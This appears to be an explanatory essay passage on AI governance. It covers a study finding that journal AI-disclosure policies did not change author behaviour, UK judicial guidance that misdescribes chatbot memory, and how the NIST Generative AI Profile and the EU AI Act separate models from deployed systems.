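He and Bu (2026) studied whether journals' AI policies change what authors do. As Lin summarizes the results, about 70% of journals had adopted policies, most of which require disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing anyway, with no detectable difference in rate between journals with and without policies, and authors rarely disclosed it. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the policies failed, because most of them require disclosure rather than prohibit AI use. The lack of disclosure is a clearer sign of failure, but misconceptions in the policies probably don't explain it, since authors can ignore an accurately worded rule just as easily.

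### Rules that name the part they regulate

A wrong explanation can also accompany good advice. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and updated in 2025, warned that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can use the information to answer other users. This confuses the company's logs with the model's knowledge. The guidance is still right to tell judges not to enter confidential information into a public chatbot, because the company may keep what they type. The explanation could mislead a judge deciding a dispute over what a chatbot "knows", but no known ruling has gone wrong for this reason.

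Rules can avoid such confusion by stating which part of a system they cover. Lin's example is the Generative AI Profile, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. It distinguishes pretrained models, adapted models and deployed systems. It also calls for developers to document fine-tuning and retrieval and to monitor a product after release. An organization that follows it would record, for example, whether a false answer came from a system with web search and whether anyone had fine-tuned the model since the last test.

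The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, and it sets separate duties for each. This lets a regulator ask one company how it trained a model and another how it uses the model to screen job applicants. Some cases are still unclear, because one company can both train the model and run the product, and an update may change both at once. Nobody has yet tested whether such rules lead to better decisions than vaguer ones.
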